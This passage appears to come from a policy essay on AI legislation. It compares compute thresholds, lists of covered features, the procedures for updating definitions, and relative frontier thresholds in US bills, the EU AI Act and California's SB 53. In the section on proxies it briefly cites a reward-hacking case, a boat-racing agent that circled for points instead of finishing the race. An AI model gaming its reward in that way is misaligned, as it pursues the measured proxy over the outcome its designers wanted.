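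The bill gives officials no power to enter premises, issue subpoenas or question employees under oath, and it doesn't protect whistleblowers. Officials can request materials only for systems above 10^26 operations, so they could not obtain the records of the smaller distilled model this way. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the department would have no formal regulatory oversight but expects the duty to supply information, backed by penalties, to work as regulation anyway. That is plausible for documents officials know to ask for, but the duty is less likely to uncover a run that nobody has mentioned.

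The FRONTIER Act would give more thorough access, but not to every developer. Licensed outside assessors would see unredacted material from very large developers, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The laboratory without sales, in the base tier, would have no such assessor. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Much of the evidence for suspending the laboratory's development might have to come from its own reports.

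### How a proxy stops serving its purpose

Even a well-enforced rule can stop working, because a threshold and a list of features are both proxies for the danger the law is meant to address. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term *governance misspecification* for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The paper borrows "misspecification" from AI safety, where a system is misspecified if what its designers wrote down doesn't produce what they wanted. For example, OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and the agent drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

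American export controls on supercomputers are the closest historical case to a compute threshold. The government wanted to stop other countries from using powerful computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It measured power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1991 it defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, so the government raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999. Three more increases in 2000 brought it to 85,000, more than 400 times the 1991 level.

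In the late 1990s it also became possible to link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. Each machine was below the threshold, so a buyer could legally obtain the restricted computing power by buying enough of them. Raising the threshold had stopped the controls from covering too many computers, but no threshold for single machines could prevent this workaround. The MTOPS controls nevertheless stayed in force until 2006.

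A threshold for single training runs could fail in the same way if the danger comes from many small models working together. That is a good reason to apply the floor to developers and to list features of how they use their models.

Lists of features can also become outdated. When Congress regulated home music copying in 1992, it expected digital audio tape to become standard and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. Tape never caught on, and the law was obsolete in less than six years. A federal appeals court later held that the law didn't cover an early MP3 player because the player copied music from a hard drive. An AI law that named "reinforcement learning" could have the same problem if developers found another way for models to learn from experience. "Letting an AI system change how another model is trained" would probably last longer, because it describes what the system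 is allowed to do rather than the technique used.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating the purpose in the law itself, so that a court can choose the reading that serves that purpose. There is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work. The paper also recommends frequent review, but notes that agencies often treat required reviews as a formality.

### Who may change the definition

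Legislatures have given officials very different powers to update these definitions. In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold without new legislation by adopting a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. Maldonado points out that the AI Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to change the threshold.

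California's SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions. The reviewers can recommend changes, but only the legislature can amend the statute. This protects developers from sudden changes, though a threshold may stay in force long after the reviewers have found it wrong.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has the slowest procedure. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Such a resolution normally needs approval from both chambers and the president's signature, much like a new law. Most legislation also needs 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Secretary could therefore identify a failing definition within months but wait years for Congress to approve a replacement.

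Agencies can move faster when the law allows it. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia changed its chips to comply and kept selling them there. The department did not announce a rule covering the modified chips until October 2023, a year later, but it then waived the usual 30-day wait and put the rule into effect within a week.

### A definition that follows the frontier

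Another approach is to define the frontier by comparison with the best current models, which avoids having to keep updating a numerical threshold. The EU AI Act already does this in part by defining "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, maintain and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. ARI would base the definition on compute at first and switch to capabilities once a workable definition exists.

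A relative definition based on capabilities, like any capability test, comes too late to trigger a report before training. A relative compute threshold avoids this problem, and Erben and colleagues describe one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If a rival then announced a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and a company planning a run of 10^26 would no longer have to report it.

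That company's model would not have become any safer. Developers would also find it hard to plan, and a company could influence everyone's threshold by choosing when to disclose its largest run. Erben and colleagues therefore prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. They suggest publishing projected thresholds so that developers don't discover mid-run that the rule has changed. At the growth rates they cite, the compute used in the largest runs doubles roughly every six months, so a threshold meant to follow the frontier would need frequent review.

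Each part of a layered rule can have its own procedure. A relative threshold could work for the floor, if the authority published it twice a year and kept the spending test as an alternative. A relative threshold would be a poor way to define incidents, because a stolen model doesn't become less dangerous when somebody trains a larger one. The list of features will probably need the most frequent changes. An agency could quickly add a feature on a temporary basis, for up to two years, and hold a full public consultation before making it permanent. The statute should spell out both steps, because courts have set aside IRS notices that skipped public comment.

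The reports would show where the list of features needs work. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, and 14 come from activities that required no advance notice. Those 14 probably share something that the list leaves out. If a listed feature produces 300 notices in two years and officials never ask about any of them, they should narrow or remove it. The law could require a review whenever the number of incidents from activities that required no notice, or the number of notices that prompted no questions, passes a set level. This would make it harder to treat the review as a formality.
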